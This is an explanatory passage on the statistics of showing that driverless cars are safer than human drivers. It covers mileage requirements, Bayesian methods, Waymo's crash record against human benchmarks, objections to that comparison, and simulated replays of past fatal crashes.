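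Kalra and Paddock imagined 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, which would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and 518 years to cover 11.3 billion. The software researcher Derek Jones called such figures silly in a mailing-list exchange with Lorenzo Strigini, who studies software reliability at City St George's, University of London (Strigini 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). Jones pointed out that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether a car is safe enough to be allowed on the road in large numbers. By the time 100,000 cars are driving, someone has already made that decision. Aviation regulators face the same difficulty. They know that most airliners turned out to be safe, but they have to judge a new type before it has carried many passengers.

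### A much safer fleet needs far fewer miles

Those billions of miles are needed mostly because the calculation assumes the fleet is only slightly better than people. Showing that a fleet is 80% better takes far fewer miles, but RAND's formula can't be used to calculate how many. It gives 177 million miles, less than the 275 million that even a fleet with no deaths must drive. The formula relies on an approximation that Kalra and Paddock recommended only for more than 30 expected failures, although they applied it to improvements of up to 90%.

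For small numbers we can use the Poisson distribution directly. If we expect *m* deaths, the chance of exactly *k* is

e⁻ᵐ × *m*ᵏ / *k*!

Over 578 million miles, human drivers would cause 6.3 deaths on average. The chance that they would cause two or fewer is e⁻⁶·³ × (1 + 6.3 + 19.8), or 5%. So a fleet that drives this far with at most two deaths has shown, with 95% confidence, that it is safer than human drivers. A fleet whose true death rate is 80% lower than that of human drivers would cause 1.26 deaths on average, and has an 87% chance of causing two or fewer.

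A shorter test allows fewer deaths and is easier to fail by bad luck:

| Deaths allowed | Miles | Chance of passing if 80% safer | Chance of passing if 50% safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 55% | 22% |
| 1 | 435 million | 75% | 31% |
| 2 | 578 million | 87% | 39% |
| 3 | 711 million | 93% | 46% |

The company has to choose a row before it starts. If it checked its record at each of the first three distances and stopped as soon as it passed, a fleet no safer than human drivers would pass about 9% of the time instead of 5%.

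The next table gives the distance for at least 80% power, using RAND's formula and then a Poisson test.

| True improvement | RAND's formula | Poisson test |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 215 billion miles | 220 billion miles |
| 20% | 11.3 billion | 13 billion |
| 50% | 1.1 billion | 1.8 billion |
| 67% (three times safer) | 430 million | 840 million |
| 80% (five times safer) | 180 million | 580 million |
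| 90% (ten times safer) | 70 million | 440 million |

A company needs a few hundred million miles to show that a very safe fleet is safer than human drivers, but billions to show that a slightly safer one is. Regulators could shorten the test by requiring a company to show only that its fleet is not much worse than human drivers, a rule Kalra and Paddock mention. If "much worse" means 20% worse, a company whose fleet is actually 20% better would need about 3.7 billion miles instead of 13 billion.

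All these figures are calculated as if the human death rate were known exactly. Random error in that rate matters little, because human drivers cover so many miles. When Waymo tested this using 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles of its own driving, its confidence interval hardly changed once the human sample exceeded 100 million miles. But a larger sample doesn't correct a benchmark that covers the wrong roads or misses unreported crashes. The human death rate also changes over time. It fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013, so a fleet that takes ten years to show a lower rate may by then be compared with safer drivers in safer cars.

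### Using injuries to predict deaths

Researchers can show a lower injury rate much sooner than a lower death rate because injuries are more common. RAND put the human rate at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, or about 70 for every death. Showing a 20% improvement with 80% power takes 161 million miles for injuries and 11.3 billion for deaths.

Cars that crash less often should also cause fewer deaths. The safety engineer Peter Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, suggested counting crashes because seat belts and airbags will keep stopping crashes from becoming deaths, whoever is driving. The skills that prevent nonfatal injuries, such as noticing a car early and leaving enough room, also prevent deaths.

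We can test the argument by splitting the death rate in two:

deaths per mile = injuries per mile × deaths per injury

Injury figures don't show how likely each injury is to be fatal. If a fleet has 80% fewer injuries than human drivers, it also has fewer deaths unless each injury is at least five times as likely to be fatal. That would be a very large difference, but it could happen in two ways.

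One is a change in where and how fast the cars drive. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, the IIHS study of companies' crash reports, judged that 14% of crashes involving a stationary robotaxi were serious enough to report to the police, compared with 55% of those involving a robotaxi travelling at 45 mph or more. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026) also links the most severe injuries in automated-vehicle crashes to speed and the type of road. Driverless Waymo cars did not use freeways in the years IIHS studied, so their injury record from those years is weak evidence of how deadly they would be on one.

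The mix of crashes can also change on the same roads. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that a type of crash becomes a smaller share of the total if its rate falls faster than the total does. In Waymo's figures, there were 12 airbag crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 241 expected, but 9 head-on airbag crashes, compared with 13 expected. Head-on crashes, which are especially deadly, therefore made up 11% of airbag crashes instead of the expected 3%. The numbers are too small to show whether Waymo is worse at avoiding head-on crashes than other types, but they illustrate how a fleet's remaining crashes could become deadlier on average.

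The other possibility is a rare fault that almost always kills. Human drivers who notice a danger late usually brake before they hit it, whereas software that never detects the danger will hit it at full speed. Suppose a fleet prevents 80% of ordinary injuries and deaths but has a fault of this kind that kills one person every 100 million miles:

| Per 100 million miles | Human drivers | Fleet without the fault | Fleet with the fault |
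|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries, including fatal ones | 77 | 15.4 | 16.4 |
| Deaths | 1.09 | 0.22 | 1.22 |

The faulty fleet has 79% fewer injuries than human drivers but 12% more deaths. Counting only serious injuries wouldn't make the fault much easier to detect. Waymo's human benchmark is about 21 crashes with a serious injury or death per 100 million miles. A fleet with 80% fewer of these crashes, plus one caused by the fault, would have 5.2 over the same distance, still 75% fewer than human drivers.

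Such a fleet could therefore look excellent after a few months without injuries. Its engineers would be more likely to find the fault by studying individual near-misses, especially any in which the car didn't brake. A large fall in injuries on the same kind of road is strong evidence of a fall in deaths from dangers that robotaxis share with human drivers, but much weaker evidence about failures that only software has.

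### Adding what engineers knew beforehand

RAND's calculation uses only the distance a car has driven, but engineers have also simulated the car, driven it on test tracks and checked its backup systems. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues, 2020) sets out a way to combine that evidence with the mileage.

They used Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a belief as new evidence arrives. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible death rate before the cars drive. Nobody has enough evidence to set all those probabilities, so analysts often choose a mathematically convenient curve. When there are few or no deaths, the choice of curve can largely determine the answer.

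Zhao and colleagues' conservative method requires much less from an assessor. For instance, the assessor might be 90% sure that a car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers, and have no view on the remaining 10%. The method then uses the prior that fits this statement but gives the most pessimistic result. Here, that prior gives a 90% chance that the car is exactly 100 times safer and a 10% chance that it is slightly more dangerous than human drivers. The most pessimistic prior doesn't use a much more dangerous car because such a car would soon kill someone, which would make it easier to detect.

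The odds that the car is safe start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. The death-free miles therefore have to multiply the odds by 19/9, or 2.11. Over *n* death-free miles, the odds grow by a factor of about e to the power *n* × (λ₀ − ε), where λ₀ is the human death rate and ε is a hundredth of it. So

*n* = ln(2.11) / (1.079 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 69 million miles

This is a quarter of RAND's 275 million miles. An assessor who was only 10% sure at the start would need 476 million miles, and one who was 50% sure would need about 273 million, almost the same as RAND's figure.

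The reduction in required miles comes entirely from the prior confidence, so an operator has to justify that confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest relying on simple safety systems that are separate from the machine learning and that engineers can check by conventional means. An assessor could also check how often similar systems turned out to be as safe as their designers expected. But 90% confidence in a hundredfold improvement is a strong claim for a new technology, and a company has a strong incentive to make it. Strigini acknowledges that confidence after a period of safe driving depends heavily on confidence before it.

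With one death, the same formula requires about 1.6 billion miles instead of 69 million. This is partly because the method allows that a car that met its goal might be almost perfect, with one death per 10¹⁵ miles. Such a car would almost never kill anyone, so a death is strong evidence for the dangerous alternative. An assessor who thought no car could be that safe could use a less extreme figure and would need fewer miles.

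### New software and new cities

The calculations so far assume that the car and its surroundings stay the same, but real fleets change both. Waymo drove roughly 100 million rider-only miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace, 275 million miles would take about 16 months. Few companies would leave their software unchanged for that long, and they shouldn't if they know of a fault they can fix. After each update, however, it is unclear how many of the earlier miles still count.

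Zhao and colleagues calculated this for a car that has driven 69 million death-free miles with the 90% prior confidence above. The company then changes the software or moves the car to another city. How many more death-free miles it needs depends on how sure the assessor is that the change has not made the car more dangerous:

| Confidence that the car is no more dangerous | Further death-free miles |
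|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

At 80% confidence, the changed car needs more miles than the original needed when it was new. The original needed fewer because the engineers were 90% confident that it was 100 times safer. For the changed car, the assessor believes only that it is probably no worse than the original.

A record of steady improvement doesn't remove the problem. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) fits a learning curve in which the failure rate falls as engineers test a car and correct it. Zhao and colleagues consider such curves useful for planning but unsafe to rely on as proof. Even if ten updates each made the car safer, the eleventh may introduce a fatal fault, and the curve can't reflect it until it causes a failure. The curves often use disengagements, when a test driver takes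 over, and how often that happens depends partly on how alert and trusting the driver is.

Waymo approves each software release through its own safety process, and argues that good results on the road build confidence in that process. The argument is reasonable, but it tests the process rather than any one version of the software, so the sample size is the number of releases instead of the number of miles. By the formula *C* = 1 − *R*ⁿ, even 20 safe releases in a row show with 95% confidence only that no more than 14% of releases are unsafe. It also takes many miles to establish that any single release was safe.

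*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) extends the conservative method to reuse part of the old evidence when a car drives in the same city in winter and then in summer. In the paper's example, the assessor was 90% sure that summer was no more dangerous than winter. Even so, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure could replace only about 120 in summer, and additional winter driving helped less and less. The calculation assumes the software stays the same, and the paper leaves updates to future work.

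Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, used a method insurers use to set prices when they have little data. Jang blended each city's own crash rate with the average for all cities, giving more weight to the city's own rate if it had more driving behind it. Austin had 10.2 reported crashes per million miles, including minor ones, but its record was short, so its blended estimate was 6.1, close to the average of 5.6. Phoenix's rate was 2.9, and its blended estimate was 4.4. Part of the difference between the cities may be an artefact, because Jang divided recent miles among them according to their share of all miles since driverless service began. This probably gives too few miles to fast-growing Austin and too many to Phoenix.

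Jang's fuller model also accounts for software versions and similarities between cities. For Miami, it predicted between 0.05 and 11.3 crashes per million miles. The middle estimate was 0.7, far below the rate in any of the four cities in the data, which suggests that the model's assumptions influenced the forecast more than Waymo's record did. Measuring how similar the cities were did not clearly improve predictions, and Jang's simulations suggested that reliably detecting such a benefit would take about 12 cities.

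Better records would help with both problems. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that can fail by braking unnecessarily or by missing a real danger. They show that if a log records that the monitor failed but not how, even an assessor who tries to be cautious can end up too confident. Their example of a good log also records the software version, speed and conditions, so that engineers can tell which driving still applies after a change.

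None of these methods can prove a new version safe on its first day, so some researchers focus on limiting the harm if it isn't. Salako and Muhammad describe a scheme in which a fleet expands in stages as its safe miles accumulate. Suppose an update makes a car ten times as deadly as human drivers. We would expect 0.11 deaths in the first million miles if the company tries the update on a few cars, but 11 if it updates every car at once and the fleet drives 100 million miles before anyone finds the fault. The first million miles may well pass without a death, which would prove almost nothing, but engineers can use that time to look for smaller failures while few people are exposed.

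## Field data: the crash record of driverless fleets

Waymo's driverless cars have been in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities, and none of the usual objections is enough to explain the gap. The two known fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles through June 2026 are too few to show whether the cars also kill fewer people. For every other company, outsiders lack either the crash data or the mileage data.

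### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes how many fewer crashes its fleet has had than the human benchmark, as both a number and a percentage, which is enough to calculate the crash counts. The fleet had 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, a reduction of 94.82%. Human drivers would therefore have had 55 / 0.9482 ≈ 58 such crashes over the same distance, and Waymo had three.

| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
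|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag fired in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Airbag fired in the fleet's own car | 286 | 13 | −95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Pedestrian crash with injury | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist crash with injury | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle crash with injury | 43 | 8 | −82% |

These figures include every crash in which a Waymo car made contact, whoever caused it. In 67 of the 80 airbag crashes, only another vehicle's airbags fired. That fits a pattern of other drivers rear-ending the Waymo, since a car's airbags seldom fire when it is hit from behind. Of the 183 injury crashes, 88 were rear-end collisions, compared with 169 expected. At intersections, the fleet had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with 404 expected.

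Allowing for chance, the 82% figure for injuries could be between 79% and 85%. The serious-crash figure is less certain because it depends on three events, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 85% to 99%. Neither interval accounts for errors in the benchmark.

The count of three may also be too low. Waymo reported 92% fewer serious crashes through December 2025, or 35 fewer, which also implies three crashes, and 94% fewer through March 2026, according to Waymo (2026). The fleet therefore seems to have had no serious crashes in the first half of 2026, when it drove about 100 million miles. Human drivers would have had 20 over that distance. At its earlier rate, the fleet would have had about two, with a one in six chance of having none, so luck could explain the absence of crashes.

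Late police reports could also explain the low count of serious crashes. Waymo counts a crash as serious only when a police report grades someone's injury as A (suspected serious) or K (fatal), and it marks the crash "unknown" if it can't get the report before publication. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a federal report on a speeding SUV that hit a stopped Waymo in Scottsdale, near Phoenix, in June 2026. The SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries. Waymo counts only one serious crash in the whole Phoenix area, probably one that killed a motorcyclist in 2025, which would mean the Scottsdale crash isn't included. If the true total were six serious crashes instead of three, the reduction would be 90%.

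### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo starts with police crash files and official mileage for the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways and corrects for unreported injuries.

The last step adjusts for location. Crashes are more common per mile in dense parts of a city, and robotaxis spend more of their time there than the average driver does. Waymo divides each city into small areas and computes

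benchmark = sum over all areas of (share of Waymo's miles in the area × human crash rate in the area)

Suppose human drivers have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their average is three. If Waymo does three quarters of its driving downtown, its human benchmark, adjusted for where it drives, is 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2, or five. Without the adjustment, a fleet as safe as human drivers would appear to crash 67% more often. The change dates from October 2024, according to Waymo's release notes (2025).

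The adjustment has a large effect. IIHS researchers calculated human crash rates for the same cities without it, using the whole urban area around each city. The table compares the two benchmarks after raising the IIHS rates by the same correction for unreported injuries.

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's benchmark | IIHS human rate, corrected | Waymo's cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.96 | 0.56 |
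| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 2.54 | 0.86 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.09 | 0.52 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.87 | 0.67 |

The Waymo and IIHS benchmarks are nearly the same in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's is 3.6 times the IIHS figure. Some of that gap is justified, because the IIHS rate covers quiet suburbs as well as the crowded centre. But Waymo's cars have only slightly more injury crashes per mile in San Francisco than in Phoenix, while its benchmark is more than three times as high there. Either the cars are especially good at avoiding whatever makes San Francisco's streets dangerous for human drivers, or the benchmark there is too high. San Francisco accounts for more than half of the 1,024 expected injury crashes, so an error in its benchmark would noticeably change the total.

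### Studies by reviewers, insurers and IIHS

The method has passed peer review. Kusano and colleagues, all Waymo researchers or collaborators, published *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type* in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. Over 56.7 million miles, they found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. The fleet has since driven nearly four times as far, and the intersection figure is still 96%. Reviewers can check whether the method is sound and the conclusions follow, but they don't audit the company's mileage.

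Insurance claims are a closer measure of blame, because people normally claim against the driver they hold responsible. Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, worked with Waymo to compare claims over 25 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers. The study found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. Waymo's cars had nine property claims and two injury claims, while human drivers would have had about 78 and 26 over the same distance. Because there were only two injury claims, the 95% confidence interval for the injury reduction is wide, from 72% to 99%. An earlier study over 3.8 million miles found 76% fewer property claims and no injury claims.

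The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety did the most independent study. Teoh and colleagues decided for themselves which robotaxi crashes a reasonable person would have reported, and took the human crashes from police files in Arizona, California and Texas. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 64 reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million over 222 billion miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a confidence interval from 60% to 75%. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

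| City | Waymo's reportable crashes | All crashes, compared with human drivers | Injury crashes, compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | −76% | −81% |
| San Francisco | 25 | −35% | −76% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | −71% | −77% |
| Austin | 2 | +3% | No Waymo injury crashes |

Austin's result means very little, since Waymo had two crashes there and human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. San Francisco's 35% probably makes Waymo look worse than it is, because police files in California leave out many crashes that only damage property, as Waymo points out, and this lowers the human rate. In the IIHS data, 53% of human drivers' crashes in San Francisco injured someone, compared with 29% in Phoenix, and collisions in San Francisco are unlikely to be that much more harmful. Police record injuries more consistently, and the reduction in injuries is nearly the same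 in the three larger cities.

The sorting of crashes probably did not favour Waymo, because the IIHS researchers counted doubtful cases as reportable. Even among the crashes they were sure about, only 68% of the federal reports mentioned any police involvement, so human drivers might have reported fewer of them. But companies write the descriptions of their own crashes in the federal reports, a weakness that careful sorting can't fix.

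### Objections to the comparison

The evidence comes from Waymo, which reports the crashes, publishes the mileage and chose the method. However, hiding an injury crash would break a federal rule, and anyone can download the list of crashes and recompute the results. Waymo has publicly corrected the list, disclosing in January 2025 that an earlier download had wrongly marked eight crashes as having no reported injury, though its published rates had included them. The mileage is harder to check, and IIHS had to take it from Waymo's 2025 paper. But if Waymo's record were really no better than human drivers', it would have to overstate its mileage more than fivefold to show an 82% reduction.

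**Many of the cars are empty.** Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved a car with nobody inside. Of those, 19% caused a known or possible injury, compared with 45% of crashes involving occupied cars. If the two rates had been equal, at 45%, the fleet would have had about 39% more injury crashes. The same adjustment to the figures through June 2026 would shrink the reduction in injury crashes from 82% to 75%. Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard, and airbag crashes are also down by 82%.

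Empty driving is a second problem, because it adds traffic that a private car would not. In California, nearly half of Waymo's miles in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider, so the cars drove about 1.9 miles for every mile they carried someone. An 82% reduction in injury crashes per mile driven therefore becomes a reduction of about 66% per mile with a rider. The lower figure is fairer for someone who gives up driving their own car, but it understates the benefit for someone who would otherwise have taken a taxi, because taxis also drive around empty.

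**The human-driven cars are older.** Swiss Re made a second comparison using only cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The reductions fell by two percentage points, to 86% for property damage and 90% for bodily injury, so the cars' age explains little of the difference in claims. Because the claims came from people outside the company, the study provides less evidence about the effect of stronger bodies and better airbags, which mainly protect a car's own occupants.

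**The roads are easier.** Leaving freeways out of the benchmark is fair as long as the fleet's record also comes from ordinary streets. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. The mix of ordinary streets may also differ. In the IIHS study, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, although police had not recorded the limit for nearly a quarter of the human drivers' crashes. If Waymo's cars spend more time on slow streets, some of the fall in serious injuries comes from the choice of street. The location adjustment removes part of this advantage, but it doesn't account for cars taking the quieter of two parallel streets in the same area.

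Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because the official mileage is a yearly average. Any resulting error probably makes Waymo look worse. In the IIHS study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes, which suggests that its fleet drives more at night. The benchmark also includes no driving in snow, but Waymo has driven most of its miles in cities without snow.

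Even if the correction for unreported injuries is too large, removing it entirely would still leave Waymo with 74% fewer injury crashes than expected of human drivers. The expected number would fall from 1,024 to 696. That comparison is unfavorable to Waymo, because its count includes any alleged injury, even minor ones that a human driver might never report. The figures for serious injuries and airbag deployments don't use the correction.

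**The human average includes drunk drivers.** Waymo says a sober benchmark can't be calculated for each city because nobody has good enough figures for the miles that drunk and sober people drive. If we removed 30% of the serious human crashes, roughly the share of American road deaths that involve a drunk driver, and ignored the few miles drunk people drive, Waymo would have three serious crashes against 41 for human drivers, which is still 93% fewer. Teoh and colleagues accept that the average shows how people actually drive rather than how well they could, and consider both comparisons legitimate.

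The benchmark may also be out of date. The data files with Waymo's September 2025 release are labeled "2022 benchmark", and American roads have become less deadly since 2022.

Taken alone, each objection still leaves a large reduction, but all of them could be partly right. The table applies four changes to the injury figures. The fourth removes a fifth of human crashes, which is a guess at the combined effect of counting drunk drivers and using an old benchmark.

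| Change | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| No correction for unreported injuries | 696 | 183 | −74% |
| Empty cars treated as occupied | 1,024 | 253 | −75% |
| IIHS rate used for San Francisco | 625 | 183 | −71% |
| A fifth of human crashes removed | 819 | 183 | −78% |
| All four together | 340 | 253 | −26% |

The last row is too pessimistic, since people do fail to report some injuries and San Francisco's centre is busier than its suburbs. But it shows that the injury figure depends on several assumptions. Airbag crashes are more reliable evidence because the first two changes don't apply to them. Waymo would still have 74% fewer airbag crashes than human drivers even if San Francisco were given the lowest airbag benchmark of any city and a fifth of all human crashes were then removed.

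### Who caused the crashes

Most of the crashes that driverless cars still have seem to begin with another driver's mistake. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (Understanding AI, 2026) reviews federal reports on 78 Waymo crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in half of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. In another 12, someone hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction, and in 12 more, someone hit a moving one.

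Only one of the 78 crashes involved a moving Waymo hitting another road user in a way that might plausibly have been partly its fault. The car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica after braking from 17 to 6 mph. The analysis found that Waymo's other possible mistakes involved stopping too abruptly, in the wrong place or for too long.

One of these mistakes shows why being involved in a crash should be distinguished from causing it. In October 2025, a Waymo that was not approved for freeways took a wrong turn onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people complained of back pain. Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes this crash because the Waymo touched nothing. Only two of the 78 crashes were of this kind, but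 if robotaxis stop in dangerous places more often than people do, excluding such crashes will hide some of the harm.

The IIHS researchers judged that Waymo was the main contributor to five of its 64 reportable crashes and possibly to five more. Nationally, each reported crash involves about 1.8 vehicles. If one driver is mainly responsible for each crash, human drivers would have caused roughly 113 crashes over Waymo's 50 million miles. On that basis, Waymo caused 91% to 96% fewer. The Swiss Re result is close to this, which is reassuring because people who file claims don't rely on Waymo's account of the crash.

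The available figures don't suggest that robotaxis are hit from behind more often than human-driven cars, despite a common worry that they brake too suddenly for drivers behind to stop. Sudden braking may still explain individual crashes. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often than human-driven ones in two-vehicle crashes, though the confidence interval just includes no difference. In Waymo's larger record, injuries in rear-end crashes were 48% less common. This reduction is much smaller than the one at intersections, as we would expect for crashes that depend mostly on the driver behind.

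### Deaths

Three fatal crashes involving driverless Waymo cars have come to light:

- **San Francisco, January 2025.** An empty Waymo had stopped at a red light with another car behind it. A human-driven SUV hit them at high speed and caused a six-car pileup that killed one person and injured five. It was the first fatal crash involving a fully driverless vehicle, according to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*.
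- **Tempe, Arizona, September 2025.** A Waymo was turning into a parking lot when a motorcyclist hit it from behind, and another car then hit the motorcycle. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* cites the columnist Brad Templeton, who wrote that Waymo was "apparently not at fault". Templeton used to advise Waymo.
- **Dallas, August 2026.** A car hit a man, who then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

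The first two fall within the 271.3 million miles. The list may be incomplete, because nobody has published a review of the federal reports that covers the whole period. Teoh and colleagues found no deaths in reports from July 2021 to December 2024, and Understanding AI found only the Tempe death in reports from August 2025 to March 2026. Waymo counts three crashes with a serious injury or death, so there could have been at most one more fatal crash through June, unless a police report was missing.

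A Waymo does not appear to have started the chain of events in any of the three fatal crashes. Even so, counting zero deaths for the fleet and comparing that with all fatal crashes involving human drivers would be unfair, because many of those drivers also did nothing wrong. The comparison should use the same rule for both, counting either all the fatal crashes they were involved in or only those they caused.

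Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths, and it does not publish one. The IIHS data allow a rough comparison. Human drivers in Waymo's areas had 4,895 fatal-crash involvements over 222 billion miles of non-freeway driving, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is twice the national death rate of 1.10, partly because a crash with two vehicles counts as two involvements.

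At that rate, human drivers would have had 6.0 fatal-crash involvements over 271.3 million miles, and Waymo had two. If Waymo's cars were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, the chance of two or fewer would be

e⁻⁶ × (1 + 6 + 18) ≈ 6%

This result narrowly misses the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 96% fewer fatal crashes than human drivers to 21% more. An analyst who mistakenly used the national death rate would expect three deaths instead of six, so two would look unremarkable.

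Counting only crashes that Waymo caused gives a similar answer. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the human drivers involved in fatal crashes caused them. We would then expect human drivers to cause three fatal crashes over this distance, and the chance of their causing none would be 5%. Both calculations suggest fewer deaths with Waymo than with human drivers, but neither is strong evidence. They also depend on a benchmark that includes lorries and motorcycles and isn't adjusted for where Waymo drives.

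The answer could become clearer soon. The fleet drove about 51 million miles from April to June 2026, or 17 million a month. With three fatal crashes on record, it would need about 352 million miles to pass the 5% test. At that pace, it would reach that distance around the end of November. The test is fair only if Waymo fixes the distance in advance. Waymo has published its benchmark for fatal crashes and says it will make the comparison once it calculates that the fleet has driven enough to detect a difference.

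Crashes since June will also raise the count of serious injuries. In July, a car in Los Angeles seriously injured a pedestrian, then crossed the centre line and hit a Waymo, according to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*. In October, a speeding car in Atlanta hit an SUV and then a stationary Waymo, and two of the car's passengers alleged serious injuries, according to a federal report reproduced by The Machine Record. Wong (2026) reports in *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* that a crash involving two Waymo cars left one person with life-threatening injuries. Adding these three crashes, along with the Scottsdale crash and the Dallas death, would bring Waymo's total to eight serious crashes through mid-November, against roughly 74 for human drivers. The reduction would then be about 89% instead of 95%.

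### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese fleets

The same calculation isn't possible for the other American companies without their mileage. Cruise had 41 reportable crashes in driverless operation before it stopped in October 2023, and IIHS judged that its cars were or may have been the main contributor in 22% of them, compared with 16% for Waymo. These shares don't show which company crashed more often, since a company's share could be high simply because other drivers rarely hit its cars.

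Zoox reported five injury crashes from August 2025 to mid-March 2026, according to Understanding AI, whose count includes cars with a safety driver on board for companies other than Waymo. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or about five in 1.3 million miles. Zoox's crash rate would match that benchmark if its cars drove 1.3 million miles in that period, and would be 81% lower if they drove 7 million. May Mobility, which runs small services in several cities, reported two injury crashes. In one, the safety driver fell asleep with a hand on the steering wheel, which kept the car from steering, and it hit a fire hydrant.

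Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from then until mid-March 2026. It removes the descriptions from its public crash reports, so outsiders can't judge who was at fault or how severe a collision was. Driving far enough without an injury crash would be good evidence of safety. Waymo's human benchmark for Austin is 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, and a fleet that crashed at that rate would have a 5% chance of covering 920,000 miles without one. Outsiders can't tell from the crash reports whether Tesla's cars drove that far.

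Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, announced in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million driverless miles, enough to estimate an injury rate quite precisely. But the Chinese government publishes no crash data for robotaxis, and Steven Shladover, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told a newsletter that censors remove the public's posts about crashes and other problems. Foreign reporters learn of a few large failures, such as one in Wuhan in April 2026, when Apollo Go cars stopped across the city and several crashes seem to have followed. These few incidents can't show whether the fleet is safer than Chinese drivers.

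Teoh and colleagues want the US government to require companies to report miles by month and location, and to separate driverless miles from supervised ones. They also want the government to use the same injury grades in federal reports as in police files, and to stop companies from blacking out whole descriptions. Their study covered crashes only through 2024 but did not come out until July 2026, partly because the researchers had to read the reports one by one. By then, Waymo had driven more than five times the distance they studied.

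## Reconstructions, simulations and forecasts

Researchers can test a car's software in simulations of past fatal crashes instead of waiting for more deaths. Companies also rely on simulation whenever they release new software, because a new version has no driving record. Forecasters estimate how many lives over the coming decades depend on when self-driving cars go on sale.

### Replaying fatal crashes in Chandler

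Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, started with all 107 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, a Phoenix suburb where Waymo runs its driverless service. All six authors worked at Waymo. They obtained usable records for 91 crashes. Of these, 72 involved a driver Waymo's software could have replaced, meaning someone driving a car or light truck on a Waymo-mapped road with a speed limit of 45 mph or less.

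The researchers called the driver who made the first unexpected move the initiator, and the one who had to react the responder. They could replace 52 initiators and 39 responders, one at a time. An outside engineering firm worked out how each vehicle had moved, using police reports, photographs, witness statements and any data the cars had recorded. The firm didn't know that its client was Waymo or what the reconstructions were for.

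A Waymo would rarely have reached the scene at the same moment as the driver it replaced, for example because it wouldn't have been speeding. To keep timing alone from preventing the crash, the researchers calculated where the two paths would meet if neither party reacted, and chose the Waymo's starting point so that both would arrive there together. They started it far enough back that its sensors couldn't yet detect the other road user, then let the software drive. The other road user made no attempt to avoid the crash, which made the test harder than most real encounters. The researchers ran each simulation five times and kept the worst result.

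| Driver replaced by Waymo | Simulations | Collision avoided | Less severe collision | Same collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 (82%) | 4 (10%) | 3 (8%) |

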